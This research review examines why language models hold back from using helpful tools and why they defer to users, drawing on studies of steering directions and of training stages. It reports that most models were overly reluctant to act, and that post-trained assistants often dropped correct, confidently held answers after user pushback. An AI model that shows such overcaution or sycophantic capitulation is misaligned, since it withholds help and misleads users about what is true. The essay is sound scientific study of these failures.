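An agent that fails to use a tool may not have realised the tool would help, or it may have realised and held back. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* with questions about everyday situations, such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room.

They gave each situation a number for how far it is from normal, and each tool a number for what it does. A very dry room is at −2. The humidifier adds 2 and brings it to 0, an improvement of two steps, so the evidence score is +2. An industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3 and takes the room to −5, for a score of −3. In general, for a state *v* and a change *m*,

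score = |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|

and the correct answer is yes whenever the score is above zero. They then fitted a curve to how often each model said yes:

*P*(yes) = σ(*a* × (score − *τ*))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The parameter *a* measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the answers depend on the evidence. The criterion, *τ*, is the score at which the model answers yes half the time.

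Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. The models' answers depended on whether an action helped, but hardly on how much it helped. Dong and colleagues could estimate the criterion well for 21 models run without reasoning, and 18 of these were too reluctant to say yes. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10 despite being the same size, so size did not determine the criterion.

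Some of this reluctance was only a tendency to answer "no". Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. A model that is reluctant to act should still be cautious under this wording, while one that only tends to answer "no" should become more willing to act. This tendency explained nearly all the reluctance in 4 of 16 models. The other 12 remained cautious under both wordings.

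Next they tried to change each quantity on its own. They found a direction in the model's internal states that distinguished its yes answers from its no answers, steered a copy of the model along that direction, and trained the original to reproduce the copy's answers. Separately, they trained the original on the correct answers.

| Model | Sensitivity: before, after copying, after correct answers | Criterion: before, after copying, after correct answers |
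|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55, 1.09 | 2.33, −2.11, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73, 1.22 | 1.88, 0.86, 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36, 0.35, 1.56 | 2.17, 0.30, −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59, 0.42, 1.16 | 3.47, 0.19, 0.08 |

Training models to copy the steered model shifted their criterion without significantly changing their sensitivity, while training them on correct answers changed both. Training to copy the steered model also made the models more ready to act in six other benchmarks, including two where they did not answer yes or no. On the original questions, though, most of the shift was a new preference for "yes".

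This method would show whether a user's hope makes a model less sensitive or only more ready to give the welcome answer. It would not prove that a change in the criterion occurs at the response stage. If the hope made every action look one step more helpful than it is, the fitted *τ* would fall by exactly 1 and *a* would stay the same. Witt and colleagues demonstrated this problem with the Müller-Lyer illusion. The reversed question is more useful for identifying a response bias, because if the model favors "yes" under both wordings, the bias is unlikely to be a belief about humidifiers.

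### Steering away from a bias

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used steering on biases that more closely resemble a wish. They studied seven kinds of misleading cue in five assistant models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One cue was a wrong answer suggested by the user. Others were an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers, and a wrong answer that the model had supposedly given earlier.

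For each cue, they took questions that a model answered correctly without it. They averaged the model's internal states over the cases where the cue changed the answer to the suggested one, then subtracted the average over the cases where the model resisted. The resulting direction distinguished giving in from resisting on sets of questions they had not used to find it, with an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model.

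They then subtracted this direction from the state at the final position, just before the model answered. They used the highest strength that preserved at least 90% of the answers on which the model had resisted. This recovered the correct answer in 7% of the changed cases for Llama and 20% for Qwen, with the other three models in between. Random directions of the same strength recovered less than 5%.

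The biases differed in direction. The directions for a user's suggestion and for the model's own supposed earlier answer were only weakly related in most models and pointed slightly opposite ways in Llama, even though the two pressures look similar. Chen and colleagues found something comparable when they replaced a suggested answer with a bare "Are you sure?"

The state at the last position of the prompt contains the result of everything the model has done so far. If the cue had changed the model's assessment, the direction subtracted there would include that change too. Subtracting it this late in the prompt therefore does not show that the bias arises at the response stage.

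### The unexplained remainder

Steering left 80% to 93% of the changed answers wrong. Much of that remainder depends on the method, so it shouldn't be attributed to another stage. The requirement to preserve correct answers limited the steering strength, and in a separate test on Llama without that limit, the directions recovered 29%. Using a single direction also treats every case of giving in as alike internally, and steering at the last position can't undo what the model has already stored at earlier positions.

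More thorough interventions leave less sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of four attention heads, 13.5% of the answers stayed sycophantic, and replacing more heads changed little. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes replacing a small model's internal states throughout the prompt with states from a prompt without the user's opinion. The model, Gemma 2 2B, then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 65% when researchers replaced the states at a single layer. The paper suggests that the remaining 14% includes plain factual errors and cases where the model attended to the user's opinion while writing its reply.

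These figures come from different models and questions, so we can't subtract one from another. We also learn less about where a bias arose from replacing nearly everything, since that would remove a biased assessment just as well as a biased answer.

Gupta and colleagues also had the models answer with one letter and no reasoning. In a pilot with written reasoning, the direction was much weaker and largely unrelated to the one found with one-letter answers. A remainder measured on one-letter answers may therefore be a poor guide to how a model goes wrong when it reasons at length.

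### When a bias was learned and where it acts

Laubrock's results suggest that a bias from post-training can affect more than what a model says, since post-training changed early layers and, in OLMo 2, the encoding of the statements themselves. Knowing when a model acquired a bias therefore isn't enough to tell where in its processing the bias acts.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, took up the history. They tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base model to finished assistant, and separated how firmly a model held an answer from how far a claim moved it:

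lead = log *P*(own answer) − log *P*(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a lead of 2.1. A user's claim changes these to 50% and 40%, which reduces the lead to 0.2. The push is 1.9, but the answer stays the same. A model that began with a lead of 1 would have changed its answer after an equal push.

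Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty. A post-trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. Every base model already responded to claims and ranked their sources much as its post-trained version did, for example placing a professor above a stranger who is nearly always wrong. But a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, so much of what looks like deference is an effect of naming the answer.

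The tendency to give way in conversation developed differently. Base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The finished assistants dropped more than half of the answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they were most confident.

When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to that answer 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. For most of the models, the firmness of the original answer made little difference, and OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because evidence should overturn weakly held answers more easily than strongly held ones.

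That is some of the better evidence for a response-stage error in a language model. An extremely large shift in the model's assessment would also overturn every answer, but it is hard to see why the same words should count as so much stronger evidence after the model has answered, when a user who disagrees after seeing an answer reveals only slightly more than one who speaks first. However, Yao and colleagues measured only the answer, so a probe would still have to show that the assessment had not changed.

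Gupta and colleagues concluded instead that post-training largely creates the susceptibility to these biases. Four of their five base models gave in to cues less than 5% as many times as the finished assistants did. Firmness can't explain the disagreement between the two teams, because firmer assistants should give in less often than base models. The teams also worded and formatted their prompts differently, which may matter a good deal for base models.

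*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, qualifies the earlier conclusion. It finds that the attention heads behind these biases already exist after pretraining, that a small amount of ordinary assistant training activates them in chats, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens their effect. When the researchers swapped the attention in six middle layers between versions from before and after reinforcement learning, each version's response to a suggested answer moved most of the way to the other's. Post-training had mainly changed how strongly the models used attention heads they already had. Those heads are in the middle of the network, where a suggestion could still affect either the assessment or the answer.

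Yao and colleagues tested several sentences, including "For reasons of my own, I'm really hoping the answer is B." This one expresses a wish without claiming knowledge, but they don't discuss its effect separately. A researcher could give it to every version of a model, reverse the hoped-for answer, and subtract the effect of just mentioning B. Probes on the same runs would then show whether the hope starts to change the model's answer at a different point in training than it starts to change the model's assessment.
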